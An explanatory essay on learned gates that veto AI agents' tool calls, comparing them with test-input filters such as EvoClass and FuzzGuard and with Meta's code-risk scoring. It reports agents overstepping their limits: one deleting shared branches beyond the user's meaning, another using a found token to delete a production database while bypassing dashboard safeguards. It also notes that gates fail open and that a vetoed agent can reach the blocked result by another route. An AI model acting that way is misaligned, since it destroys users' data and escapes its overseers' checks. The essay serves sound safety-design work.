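# Learned filters that veto an AI agent's actions before they run, and where the comparison with software testing fails

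## Agents, production systems and the two errors a filter can make

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by issuing commands to software, step by step. Companies connect agents to the systems that hold their customer records and run their websites, where a wrong command changes real data. An obvious safeguard is a filter that checks each command before it runs and vetoes the dangerous ones. Software testing seems to offer a design for such a filter, because some testing tools use a classifier, trained on the results of past requests, to discard new requests that it predicts will be useless. Should a similar classifier, trained on past outcomes, veto the requests that an agent tries to send to a live system?

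Automated test generation starts from random requests. EvoMaster, an open-source tool that *Automated Test Generation for Medical Rules Web Services* (2023) evaluated at the Cancer Registry of Norway, sends them to a web service, measures how much of the program's code they reach, and mutates them to reach more. These requests often contain malformed data or lack login details, so many fail. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues logged 13,985 of them in *Cost Reduction on Testing Evolving Cancer Registry System* (2023), and about 40% did not succeed.

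An agent's requests could pass through the same kind of predictor. However, a predictor that screens out useless requests could miss harmful ones, because harmful requests often succeed.

### What an agent sends, and what comes back

OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines an agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them partly by itself, and can use tools to reach its goals. The tools matter because a language model on its own only produces text, which other software has to turn into action. One common standard for doing this is the Model Context Protocol. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), defines a tool as a function that a server offers to the model under a unique name, with a description of the inputs it accepts. A tool call is one use of that function and consists of its name and the arguments. The specification gives the example of a call to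 `get_weather` with the location "New York".

The model selects a tool and writes the arguments, and a program called the client sends the call to the server. The client then returns the result to the model, which produces its next step. Because every call passes through the client, the client can hold a call back. Some agents also have a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, where a single tool call can contain almost any command.

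Many tool calls end up as API requests. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. *Testing RESTful APIs* (Golmohammadi, Zhang and Arcuri, 2022) describes the style most common on the web, in which every piece of information has an address and a verb specifies what the server should do with it. GET on `/employees/42` fetches the record of employee 42. POST on `/employees` adds a new employee, PUT and PATCH change a record, and DELETE removes one.

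The server answers with a status code, a three-digit number that describes the result. *HTTP Semantics*, the RFC Editor's standard for web requests, defines codes that begin with 2 as meaning that the server received, understood and accepted the request, with 200 as the general code for success. Codes that begin with 4 indicate a mistake by the sender, such as missing credentials, and codes that begin with 5 indicate a failure in the server. For a deletion, the standard recommends 204 if the server has carried it out and has no further information to send, or 202 if it has accepted the request but not yet acted on it. These codes describe how the server handled the request and don't record whether anybody wanted it done.

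A production system is the live system that real users and real data depend on, as opposed to a test copy. Isaku and colleagues report that at the Cancer Registry of Norway, a new rule for checking patient data starts in a development environment, moves to a test environment and reaches production only after corrections. The software may be nearly identical in all three environments. The server can return the same response code whether a request destroys a hundred made-up records in the test copy or real ones in production.

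### A bulk delete that the server would accept

Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its customer API, and a manager types "clean up inactive accounts". The agent lists the customers, picks out those who have not ordered for two years, and proposes a single request to delete all 4,000 accounts. The request is well formed, the credentials are valid and the accounts exist, so the server would return a 200 (success) status.

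The manager may have wanted exactly this, or may have meant that the agent should deactivate the accounts, take them off the mailing list, or draw up a list for someone to look at first. Perhaps the shop needs some of those records for warranty claims, and the manager had no right to order the deletion. A classifier that predicts status codes would correctly predict success in each of these cases.

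Real shop software routinely offers such requests. *Bulk Delete Customers*, from the SKU.io platform's documentation, describes an endpoint that deletes customers by identifier or deletes all those that match a filter. It returns 200 on success, 401 if the access token (the software's password) is missing or expired, and 403 if the token lacks the required permission. Square's *Bulk delete customers* describes a request that takes a list of customer identifiers and needs only the permission to write customer data. The Square request uses the verb POST, so a rule that checked only for DELETE would let it through.

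The consequences of a small mistake vary between APIs. In a deprecated version of the API of BigCommerce, another shop platform, the request described in *Delete Customers* deletes all customers by default, in batches of up to 100. The newer version requires a list of customers, and a request without one changes nothing but still returns 204, a success code. WooCommerce's *Customers* documents deletion singly or in batches. WooCommerce has no recycle bin for customers, and the code listed in WP Kama's *WC_REST_Customers_V1_Controller::delete_item* rejects a deletion with error 501 unless the request includes a flag named `force`. An agent that receives this error can correct its request by adding the flag.

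The word "unauthorized" has two meanings here. The 401 and 403 codes concern what the token permits the software to do, while the manager's sentence concerns what a person wanted done. Below, an unsafe action is one that causes damage or goes beyond what the responsible person has authorized, even if the token permits it.

Agents have made this mistake in practice. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case from its internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

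A more damaging case occurred in April 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts software for others. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token on a customer's computer and used it to delete a production storage volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The request carried a valid token, so the API executed it immediately, as it would have for a deployment script, with no way to undo it. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and the outage lasted 30 hours according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Computing reports that the call also wiped the backups, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway has since recovered all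 the data.

### Where a gate sits

A gate is a check that allows or blocks a tool call before it runs. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of gates for agents that probe computer systems for security holes, puts the idea formally. Let $a_k$ be the call that the agent proposes at step $k$, and let $\tau_{<k}$ be the history up to that point, meaning the earlier calls and their results. The gate is then a function

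$$J_{\text{pre}}(\text{policy},\ \varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k)) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where the policy is a fixed description of what the agent may do, and $\varphi$ is the strategy for turning the history and the proposed call into an input for the judge. The result of $a_k$ is missing from the formula because it does not exist yet. A judge that works after the fact can count the customers who have disappeared. A gate has to work out from the request, and from what came before it, that they would.

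The simplest gate is a person. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show confirmation prompts. But people tire of prompts. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93% of them, and cites this fatigue as a reason to let a classifier handle approvals.

An agent can keep working after a veto. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the gate stops a rejected call before it reaches the tool and sends the agent the reason in place of a result. The agent may then make a new plan, which in the shop might be to ask the manager a question or to make 4,000 single deletions. The design is also "fail-open", which means that a call goes ahead if the gate crashes. This spares users some needless blocks, but a bug that crashes the gate then has the same effect as a decision to allow the call.

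A gate also cannot stop an action that does not pass through it. The agent in the Railway case used a general-purpose command-line program to send its request straight to Railway's API, bypassing the protections the company had built into its dashboard and other tools. The request would have reached a gate on the agent's shell but not one on Railway's own agent tools.

### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

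Some gates apply rules that a person wrote. *Reason Less, Verify More* defines such a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns only "allow" or "reject". It uses no language model, writes nothing, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The shop could have a rule that rejects any deletion of more than ten customers, or of a customer with an open order. Its staff can read such a rule and know exactly what it will do, but they cannot easily write one that rejects any action the manager did not intend.

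The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, supports a very crude rule. It classes GET and three other verbs as "safe", meaning essentially read-only, and recommends that software make users aware of any other action before requesting it. This definition of safety is narrower than a gate needs, since it would count a deletion the manager wanted as unsafe. It also relies on servers keeping the safe verbs read-only. The standard warns of websites that put an instruction such as "do=delete" in an address, so that fetching the page deletes something.

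Tool servers can attach more specific labels. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes one label for tools that only read and another for destructive tools. A client might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking and show a confirmation dialog before running destructive ones. In the post's example, which is similar to the shop's, a user asks for a clean-up of old files, the agent tries to call `delete_file`, and the client lists the files before the tool runs. A tool with no label counts as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints, and a server can falsely mark a destructive tool as read-only. A tool's label also stays the same for every call, whatever the user asked for.

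A learned gate replaces the written rule with a model trained on examples. In its textbook form, the model gives each proposed call a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for calls that look more like the unsafe examples. The operator picks a threshold, and the gate blocks every call that scores above it. If the bulk delete scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 stops it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it run. Gates built on language models often return a plain yes or no instead, and how readily they block depends partly on the wording of their instructions. Anthropic, for instance, tells the first stage of its classifier to err on the side of blocking.

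Many systems combine rules and learning. The gate in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) first applies fixed rules, which take about 0.1 milliseconds and catch forbidden tools and known dangerous patterns, such as the shell command that deletes a folder and its contents. Calls that pass then go to a small language model, which takes about 800 milliseconds, unless they use one of a few tools that the designers regard as harmless. The model was trained on 273 examples from live sessions, each labelled "block" or "allow". That is a small number for such an open-ended task, and the examples may well include nothing like a bulk deletion of customers.

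### Counting the errors

A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe action that the gate allows, and a false block is a safe action that it stops. In statistics, these are a false negative and a false positive, with "unsafe" as the positive class. The table shows invented figures for a gate that has handled 10,000 proposed calls.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
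| Unsafe calls | 80 (correct) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe calls | 99 (false blocks) | 9,801 (correct) | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe calls that the gate allows, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-block rate is the share of safe calls that it stops, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all proposed calls that are unsafe, which in the table is 1%. If the operator lowers the threshold, calls move from the "allows" column to the "blocks" column in both rows, which reduces misses but increases false blocks.

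Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these two errors. The gate in the table judges 9,881 of 10,000 calls correctly, or 98.8%. A gate that allowed every call would judge 9,900 correctly, or 99%, with a miss rate of 100%.

The share of blocked calls that are unsafe also depends on the base rate. In the table, 80 of the 179 blocked calls are unsafe, about 45%. If only 10 calls in 10,000 were unsafe and the gate kept the same two error rates, it would catch 8 unsafe calls and stop about 100 safe ones, so more than nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes. Operators who see mostly mistaken blocks will be tempted to raise the threshold, which lets more unsafe calls through.

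Nobody knows the base rate of unsafe actions for agents in general, and it must differ between a shop and a software company. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of research by Anthropic, reports that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its data appeared irreversible. This is a rough guide to how many are unsafe, because people authorize permanent deletions every day and a reversible action can still do damage. Still, it suggests that the actions a gate most needs to catch are a small share of all actions.

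Misses are harder to measure than false blocks because dangerous actions are rare. To measure false blocks, Anthropic could run its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. To measure misses in real use, it had only 52 actions, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to notice and label it. With 52 examples, one more or one fewer miss changes the measured miss rate by about two percentage points.

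## How testing tools learn which requests to skip

EvoMaster, which generated the requests in Isaku and colleagues' log, treats testing as a search problem. *Generating REST API Tests With Descriptive Names* (2025) describes the general method. The tester chooses a fitness function, which scores how good a set of tests is, and an algorithm searches for tests that raise the score. The score usually rises with code coverage (how much of the program the tests run) and the number of faults the tests reveal.

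*Fuzzing Microservices* (2022) describes how EvoMaster's default algorithm works when it has access to the program's internals. The algorithm treats each line of code, branch, status code and fault as a separate target. It starts with no tests. As it generates and mutates requests, it records which targets each one reaches. After a set share of the available time, it concentrates on mutating the tests that have recently improved. At the end, it outputs the best test for each target.

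Suppose an online shop's API rejects negative prices. A random request to add a product at a price of −3 runs the code that rejects it. A mutation changes the price to 3, and the new request runs the code that saves the product. EvoMaster keeps both requests because they run different lines of code.

In white-box testing, the testing tool can see inside the program. In black-box testing, EvoMaster has only the API's published description and the server's responses. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvoMaster generates requests at random by default in this mode. EvoMaster still keeps any test that reaches something new, such as a status code that an endpoint has not returned before.

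### Training a filter on ten hours of requests

Isaku and colleagues wanted to test GURI, a program that applies medical rules to the Cancer Registry's patient records. For example, one rule requires the "basis" code to be greater than 32 if a message of type H has surgery code 96 (Laaber, Ali and colleagues, 2024, *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice*). GURI reports whether the record passes or fails each rule, looks dubious, or falls outside the rule's scope. Random data seldom meets a rule's conditions. In *Automated Test Generation for Medical Rules Web Services*, black-box EvoMaster applied only 13% to 26% of the rules for validating messages, although it applied all of the rules for combining messages into cases.

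Isaku and colleagues therefore built EvoClass, an extension of EvoMaster that predicts whether GURI will process each request successfully and discards those predicted to fail. EvoClass is a test-input filter, a classifier that decides which generated test requests to run. They used the black-box mode because it had exercised the medical rules better in the earlier study.

To collect training data, Isaku and colleagues ran EvoMaster for ten hours on the first version of GURI, which produced a log of 13,985 requests and responses. About 60% of the responses had status 200, 35% had status 500, and 5% had status 302, a redirect that GURI returned when a request lacked login details. The researchers labelled a record 1 if the status was 200 and 0 otherwise.

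They then removed every feature that was available only after EvoMaster ran a request, such as the request's fitness score. The remaining features described the request itself, such as whether it included login details, whether its dates had a valid format, and how many cancer messages it contained. They also dropped the HTTP verb, which had no predictive value because both endpoints they tested use POST.

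Isaku and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written rule could have caught the requests without login details. They used machine learning for the 500 errors, which depended on too many combinations of values for anyone to list. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the request. EvoClass uses 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep. In a pilot comparison of four methods, the random forest was right 95.4% of the time, and the next best, logistic regression, 84.2%.

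In use, EvoMaster generates a request as before but passes it to the classifier before sending it. If the classifier predicts success, EvoMaster sends the request to GURI. Otherwise, it drops the request.

### What the filter skipped

Isaku and colleagues tested EvoClass on ten versions of GURI's rules, dating from December 2017 to January 2022, in each of the registry's three environments. For each of the 30 combinations, they did 30 one-hour runs of EvoMaster with the filter and 30 without it, for a total of 1,800 hours of computing.

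The whole experiment ran on a research computing cluster. The earlier study, by some of the same researchers, had used a standalone copy of GURI on the same cluster. "Production" therefore probably refers to the production version of the rules, and the experiment is not evidence that a filter like this is safe to put in front of a live system.

EvoClass skipped about 31% of EvoMaster's requests. Its reported accuracy was about 91%, and about 87% of the requests it let through succeeded. These figures hardly changed from version to version, even though the number of validation rules grew from 30 to 70 and the classifier had learned only from the first version. Isaku and colleagues attribute this to the data format, which changed little. The classifier seems to have learned what an acceptable record looks like and little about the medical rules.

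A test-input filter can make two kinds of error. A wrong skip is a request that the filter discards although running it would have been useful, and a wasted run is a useless request that it lets through. If "useful" means "returns status 200", as it did for EvoClass, the results for the first version in the development environment look like this:

| | EvoMaster ran it | The filter skipped it |
|---|---|---|
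| Would succeed | 28,527 | unknown (counted as 0) |
| Would fail | 4,137 (wasted runs) | unknown (counted as 14,807) |
| Total | 32,664 | 14,807 |

The filter received 47,471 requests and skipped 14,807 of them, or 31.2%. EvoMaster ran the other 32,664, and 4,137 of those failed, so the precision (the share of executed requests that succeeded) was 87.3%.

### Where the 100% recall comes from

Isaku and colleagues also report a recall of 100% in all 30 combinations. Recall here is the share of would-be successes that the filter lets through, so 100% would mean that it never made a wrong skip. But EvoMaster never ran the skipped requests, and there are no responses to show how many of them would have succeeded. If $w$ is the number of wrong skips, then for this version

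$$\text{recall} = \frac{28{,}527}{28{,}527 + w}.$$

Recall is 100% only if $w = 0$, that is, if every skipped request is counted as a correct skip. On that assumption, even a filter that skipped requests at random would score 100%. The reported accuracy of 91.3% depends on the same assumption, because it is (28,527 + 14,807) / 47,471, where 14,807 is the number of skipped requests. If one in ten of those requests would have succeeded, recall would be 95% and accuracy 88%. Precision would not change, because it uses only requests that EvoMaster ran.

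The pilot comparison is better evidence because its classifier judged logged requests whose outcomes were already known. The classifier's reported recall on this held-out data was 94.2%. This must be an average over two classes, the successful requests and the failing ones, because the reported precision, recall and combined score are consistent only if each is averaged that way. The figure therefore does not mean that the filter discards about 6% of the good requests. If 60% of the held-out requests were successes, as in the full log, then an average recall of 94.2% and an accuracy of 95.4% imply that the classifier recognized nearly all of the successes and about 88% of the failures.

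In the later results, if all 14,807 skipped requests would have failed, then 40% of the requests in that run were failures, the same share as in the training log. So EvoClass probably made few wrong skips on this system. The 100% figure does not establish this, because its calculation assumes that every skip was correct. Any filter that prevents the outcome it predicts has the same problem.

### How much testing the filter saved

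The 31% saving is a share of the requests that EvoMaster generated with the filter on. Without the filter, EvoMaster ran 93,558 requests in the same hour on the same version. With it, EvoMaster generated only about half as many, including the ones it skipped. One likely reason is that EvoClass sends each request to a separate Python program and waits for the prediction. The gap was smaller for some versions, but in all 30 combinations EvoMaster without the filter ran more requests than EvoClass generated.

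The filter's value therefore depends on whether the tester is short of server capacity or time. In the first development version, GURI checked about 16 rules for each request that EvoClass sent, compared with 11 for each unfiltered request. That helps if the aim is to put less load on the server, which was one of the reasons Isaku and colleagues gave for building the filter. But over the hour, the unfiltered tool triggered about 1,054,000 rule checks and EvoClass about 534,000, so a tester with spare server capacity and a deadline would have done better without the filter.

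Isaku and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in rule coverage between the two tools. They measured coverage as the share of all rule checks in which GURI applied the rule in full, which for the first development version was 14.5% with the filter and 15.0% without it. This measure leaves out rules that never ran, so a filter could stop the tests from ever reaching some rule and still score the same.

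The filter also probably didn't change this share much. If 60% of the unfiltered requests succeeded, as in the training log, then both tools triggered about 19 rule checks per successful request. This suggests that failing requests triggered almost none, in which case removing them would leave the mix of rule checks nearly unchanged.

Planting known faults would be a harder test. Laaber and colleagues did this for unfiltered tools on the same system. They made 2,279 small changes to the rules, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than or equal to", and counted how many the generated tests detected. The best tools caught at least 96%. Running the same experiment with and without EvoClass would show whether any skipped requests were needed to find a fault.

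### Failures that a tester wants to see

A tester may want a request to fail, because a 500 error often points to a bug in the program. *EvoMaster* (2019) reports that the tool found 38 distinct bugs in three APIs through requests that produced such errors. Volkswagen has used EvoMaster since 2023. *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (Arcuri, Poth and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and gives a 500 response as its example of a crash that the tool's tests can detect. More than a third of the requests in EvoClass's training data produced a 500 error, and the filter learned to discard these requests along with those that merely lacked a login.

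This choice is defensible for GURI. The earlier study of the same system found only one distinct error in GURI's own code, so most of the 500 responses were probably repetitions of a few known problems. Isaku and colleagues wanted to test the medical rules, and a request that crashes on a badly formatted date never reaches them. But a later version could introduce a new bug that the same sort of request would trigger. A filter trained on the first version would keep discarding those requests, and the bug would stay hidden.

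Successful requests are not always useful either. In the first development version, GURI found that the rule did not apply to the record in about 85% of the rule checks that EvoClass triggered. Status 200 is a convenient stand-in for "worth running" because the server returns a status code with every response, but it only roughly matches what the tester wants. A tester with a different aim would need a different label. Someone looking for crashes could keep the same data and classifier, and run only the requests that the classifier predicts will fail.

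### Filters that predict something else

Mirabella Galvin, Martín López and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Test Input Validity for RESTful APIs*, had already trained a filter on a narrower question, whether a new API request would be valid. Many APIs restrict which inputs can go together; for example, a search might accept a radius only if the request also gives a location. Standard API description formats cannot express such rules, so randomly generated requests often break them. The filter, a neural network, learned from earlier requests and responses. On five real APIs and about 16,000 generated test cases, its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%.

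Validity is a better label than success for a tester who cares about crashes. A request can satisfy all of an API's rules and still produce a 500 error because of a bug. A filter that predicts only validity could let this request through, while one that predicts success would discard it if its prediction were correct.

FuzzGuard is a filter for fuzzing, a different kind of testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to expose bugs. A directed fuzzer aims its inputs at one suspicious piece of code. In *FuzzGuard*, Zong, Lv and colleagues found that on average 91.7% of the inputs from AFLGo, a leading directed fuzzer, never reached the target code. They trained a neural network on the raw bytes of past inputs to predict which new ones would reach it. Across 45 bugs in ten programs, the filter discarded 65.1% of inputs and made fuzzing 5.4 times as fast on average, counting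 the time spent on training and prediction.

Zong and colleagues could also directly measure how often FuzzGuard wrongly skipped an input. They first ran AFLGo without the filter and recorded its inputs, then put the same sequence through FuzzGuard. Because AFLGo had already run every input, they knew what the discarded ones did. On average, FuzzGuard discarded 0.02% of the inputs that reached the target and let through 1.9% of those that did not. This is much stronger evidence than EvoClass's 100% recall, although the figure is slightly worse.

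To allow for mistakes, FuzzGuard keeps discarded inputs in a pool and checks them again whenever it updates its model. It also runs a random sample of the inputs from each round of mutation, 5% by default, so it still gets results for kinds of input it might otherwise have stopped trying. Zong and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors come from a lack of representative examples. For instance, an input may reach the target by a route the model has never seen.

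Examples of the rare outcome can be very hard to get. For one bug, AFLGo ran more than 22 million inputs before the first one reached the target. Zong and colleagues therefore trained the model to recognize inputs that reached earlier points on the way to the target, which happens much more often. Without this step, the filter never collected enough balanced data to start training for 14 of the 45 bugs.

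Predictive test selection applies the idea to tests that already exist. When a programmer changes some code, a model predicts which tests the change might cause to fail, and only those tests run. Facebook trained such a model on a large record of past test results. It halved the infrastructure cost of testing code changes, while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure can be higher because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and any one of them exposes it.

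In test selection, a predicted failure is a reason to run the test, whereas EvoClass would treat it as a reason to skip. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that counting a test's past failures is an effective way to choose tests but cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time. Its model therefore also uses information about the change being tested.

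### Why testers can live with wrong skips

If EvoClass wrongly skips a request, it will tend to skip similar ones too. Generating many requests therefore only partly makes up for its mistakes, even though EvoMaster produced more than 47,000 in an hour with the filter running. A surer remedy is to switch the filter off from time to time and run every request, as Zong and colleagues did for their evaluation. At worst, this wastes computing time.

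On a test system, testers can also send requests again to check the result. They often need to, because the same requests do not always produce the same responses. Zhang and colleagues ran EvoMaster's generated tests 100 times on each of two machines and found tests with inconsistent results in 31 of 36 APIs. The causes included differences between the machines and data left over from earlier requests. A label from a single run therefore depends partly on chance, and a filter trained on such labels will learn some of that noise.

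The system under test can be reset. For white-box testing, EvoMaster's users write a short configuration specifying how to start, reset and stop the program. Volkswagen's testers work mostly in black-box mode, and Arcuri and colleagues list automatic clean-up of test data among the features the company needed so that its engineers could rerun the same tests. If a generated request deletes every customer in the test copy, the tester restores the data and continues testing.

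## What past outcomes can teach a filter about harm

EvoClass learned from status codes. A filter like it would let the online shop's bulk deletion run, because it would correctly predict that the request would succeed. It could also block harmless requests. If the agent looked up recent orders and mistyped a date as "2026-13-01", the server would return a 400 error and change nothing, but the filter might well predict the error and block the request.

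A different threshold would not help. Harmful and harmless requests that the server carries out return the same success codes, so the labels do not distinguish them. Blocking requests likely to succeed would stop the agent's useful work along with the deletion.

Failures are a little more informative than successes. An operator can learn from a 403 error that the agent exceeded its token's permissions, but the server has already refused that request. A failure code also doesn't guarantee that nothing happened, since a server can delete half of a batch and then crash with a 500 error.

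### The same call under different permissions

A more useful label would record whether the responsible person had authorized the action. But of two identical calls, one may be authorized and the other not. For example, the shop's bulk deletion is safe if the manager has approved the list of accounts and unsafe otherwise.

Jing, Chen and colleagues built a test out of such cases in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (October 2026). Each of their 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts, and the written policy permits it in only two of them. The operation stays the same, including the amount and the recipient, and only the evidence about permission changes. In one scenario, the policy permits a $75 refund for a returned item because an active delegation covers refunds of up to $100. Such a refund is forbidden once someone revokes the delegation.

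Three people with experience in security labelled all 200 contexts independently and agreed unanimously on 186. They settled the other 14 by discussion.

A filter that receives only the call must give the same answer in all four contexts, so it is right in exactly half of them. If it allows a share $p$ of the operations, its miss rate is $p$ and its false-block rate is $1 - p$. No amount of training data can improve on this, because the filter's input lacks the information that determines whether the call is harmful.

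Filters that also receive the policy and the evidence can do much better. Jing and colleagues tested eight on 160 of the contexts, half of them forbidden. Two got every case right: Qwen3.5-27B, a general open-weight model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which OpenAI designed to apply written policies. Three others each allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and denied between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Qwen3Guard checks text against a fixed list of harmful content, and a refund contains none, regardless of who orders it. It allowed every permitted operation but also 72 of the forbidden ones.

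The researchers also used 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where the software itself supplies the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly and approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. In that case, Bob owned a document inside a folder, and the model wrongly concluded that he could view the folder. Safeguard approved 12 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted ones.

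These results show that a model can recognize permission when someone has written it down. In the shop, the gate has one vague sentence from the manager as evidence, and the rest may be in earlier messages or in company rules that nobody gave it. Jing and colleagues tested only single decisions and left longer agent sessions to future work.

### What each kind of label records

Status codes are one of several sources of labels a company can use to train a filter. They are plentiful and immediate, but they record whether an action ran successfully rather than whether it caused harm. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls this kind of mismatch a "construct gap", meaning that the recorded outcome differs from the one the designer wants to predict.

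Human denials of proposed actions come closer to being labels for harm, because they reflect what the person wanted at the time and arrive before any damage. Approvals are less reliable, since a tired user who approves a dangerous command adds a false "safe" example to the training data.

A log of automatic blocks is even worse training data if nobody checks why each block occurred. In one of Jing and colleagues' experiments, a small model had to explain its decisions in a fixed format. It stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but also 70 of the 80 permitted ones. In 125 of these 150 blocks, the software could not read the model's answer. A new filter trained on that log would mostly learn from formatting errors.

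Incident reports record actual harm, but they are rare and come late. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand code changes at Meta cause a severe incident. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause. If the shop's agent deletes the record of a customer who has a valid warranty, nobody may find out until the customer's machine breaks a year later, and until then the log lists the deletion as harmless.

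Synthetic cases, such as Jing and colleagues' scenarios, are invented situations that experts label. A company can produce them before it deploys an agent and include as many unsafe actions as it likes. But they cover only situations someone thought of.

| Label | What it records | How common the unsafe examples are | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | How the server handled the request | No code marks harm | Immediately after the action |
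| Human denial | A person's objection to a proposed action | At most 7% of prompts at Anthropic, where users accept 93% | Before the action |
| Incident report | Harm that someone noticed and traced | About 0.2% of code changes at Meta | After the damage, sometimes long after |
| Synthetic case | An expert's judgement of an invented situation | As common as the authors choose | Before deployment |

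### What Meta learned from severe incidents

Despite these drawbacks, a model can learn a good deal about harm from incident reports. Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause a severe incident that affects users. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained versions of it on about 855,000 past changes, of which 1,981 had caused such an incident. The labels were unusually good because Meta reviews every severe incident and experts identify what triggered it, whereas most research in this field infers which change was responsible from later bug fixes.

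The researchers resampled the training data to give five harmless changes for each harmful one, so that the models wouldn't just call every change harmless. They kept the natural proportions in the test data, which consisted of about 181,000 changes from a later period, including 305 that had caused incidents.

Meta was then using a logistic regression, which computes a risk from a weighted sum of features. It had about a dozen features, such as the number of files in the change, the author's experience, and whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident. The researchers compared it with language models that read the code itself. The best model had 13 billion parameters and had already been trained on Meta's past code changes before they fine-tuned it to predict incidents. The table shows the share of incidents each model would have caught by blocking the changes it rated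 riskiest.

| Share of changes blocked | Random blocking | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression at the three levels. On changes from another part of Meta, which it had not trained on, it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents by blocking 10% of changes. A model can therefore learn a pattern from past harm and apply it to new cases.

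The same model would be weak as a gate, however. Blocking the riskiest 10% of changes would have stopped about 18,100 changes, roughly 140 for each of the 129 incidents caught, and missed 58% of incidents. Even blocking half of all changes would have missed 35 of the 305 incidents.

Meta can use a score like this because blocking a code change does fairly little harm. It applies the 5% level at weekends, when few engineers are around to fix problems, and the 50% level in busy periods such as Black Friday. An engineer whose change is blocked can wait until Monday or ask a manager for an exception. An agent whose filter blocked half of its tool calls would be useless. Most companies also have far fewer than 1,981 traced incidents to learn from, and a new agent has no record of which kinds of call have caused trouble.

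### Landing code without a human reviewer

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes need no human review. AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code its engineers submit, and reviewers cannot keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes automatically and sends the rest to people.

Most AI-written changes must pass several checks in RADAR. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including code subject to financial-reporting law. The Diff Risk Score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an automated task with a good record. A language model then reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every part belongs to a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code. Approved changes wait for a set time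 before they become part of the shared code, so a person can still reject them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed have one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes, and engineers reverse them a third as often.

The one-fiftieth figure is hard to interpret because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. The 2024 results give a rough idea of how much selection alone could explain. RADAR played no part in reviewing the changes in that test, yet the half with the lower risk scores contained only 15.4% of the incidents under the regression and 11.5% under the language model. The incident rate in the lower-risk half was therefore about one fifth of the rate in the riskier half under the regression, and about one eighth under the language model.

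Stricter thresholds would widen that gap, and RADAR's other rules also select safer changes. Some automated tasks qualify only if their changes have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. A change that only reformats code will rarely cause an outage, whoever reviews it. Some of the remaining difference may come from the language model catching real problems, but the reported figures cannot separate the two effects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

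A fairer test would randomly assign half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. The test would have to be large because incidents are rare. If other changes still cause about 2 incidents per 1,000, one fiftieth of that rate is 4 per 100,000, so even 100,000 changes in each group would produce only a handful of incidents to compare.

RADAR does show that a company can identify a large set of low-risk changes and let them through with few incidents. This supports approving an agent's routine calls automatically. It is much weaker evidence that a filter would recognize dangerous calls, because RADAR sends any doubtful change to a person.

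### A smaller study at Prime Video

Amazon's Prime Video freezes software changes during live sports broadcasts. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which changes could safely be exempted from the freeze. They started with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a code change, used a language model to extract the changes responsible, and had experts check the links between incidents and changes for 2024. After filtering, they had 149 risky changes and 2,831 others. The risky share was 5%, which matches their estimate of the share of changes to the live service that cause incidents.

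Their best model, which combines many decision trees, caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of its warnings were correct. That is about 117 risky changes caught, 32 missed and 9 false alarms. This appears far better than Meta's result.

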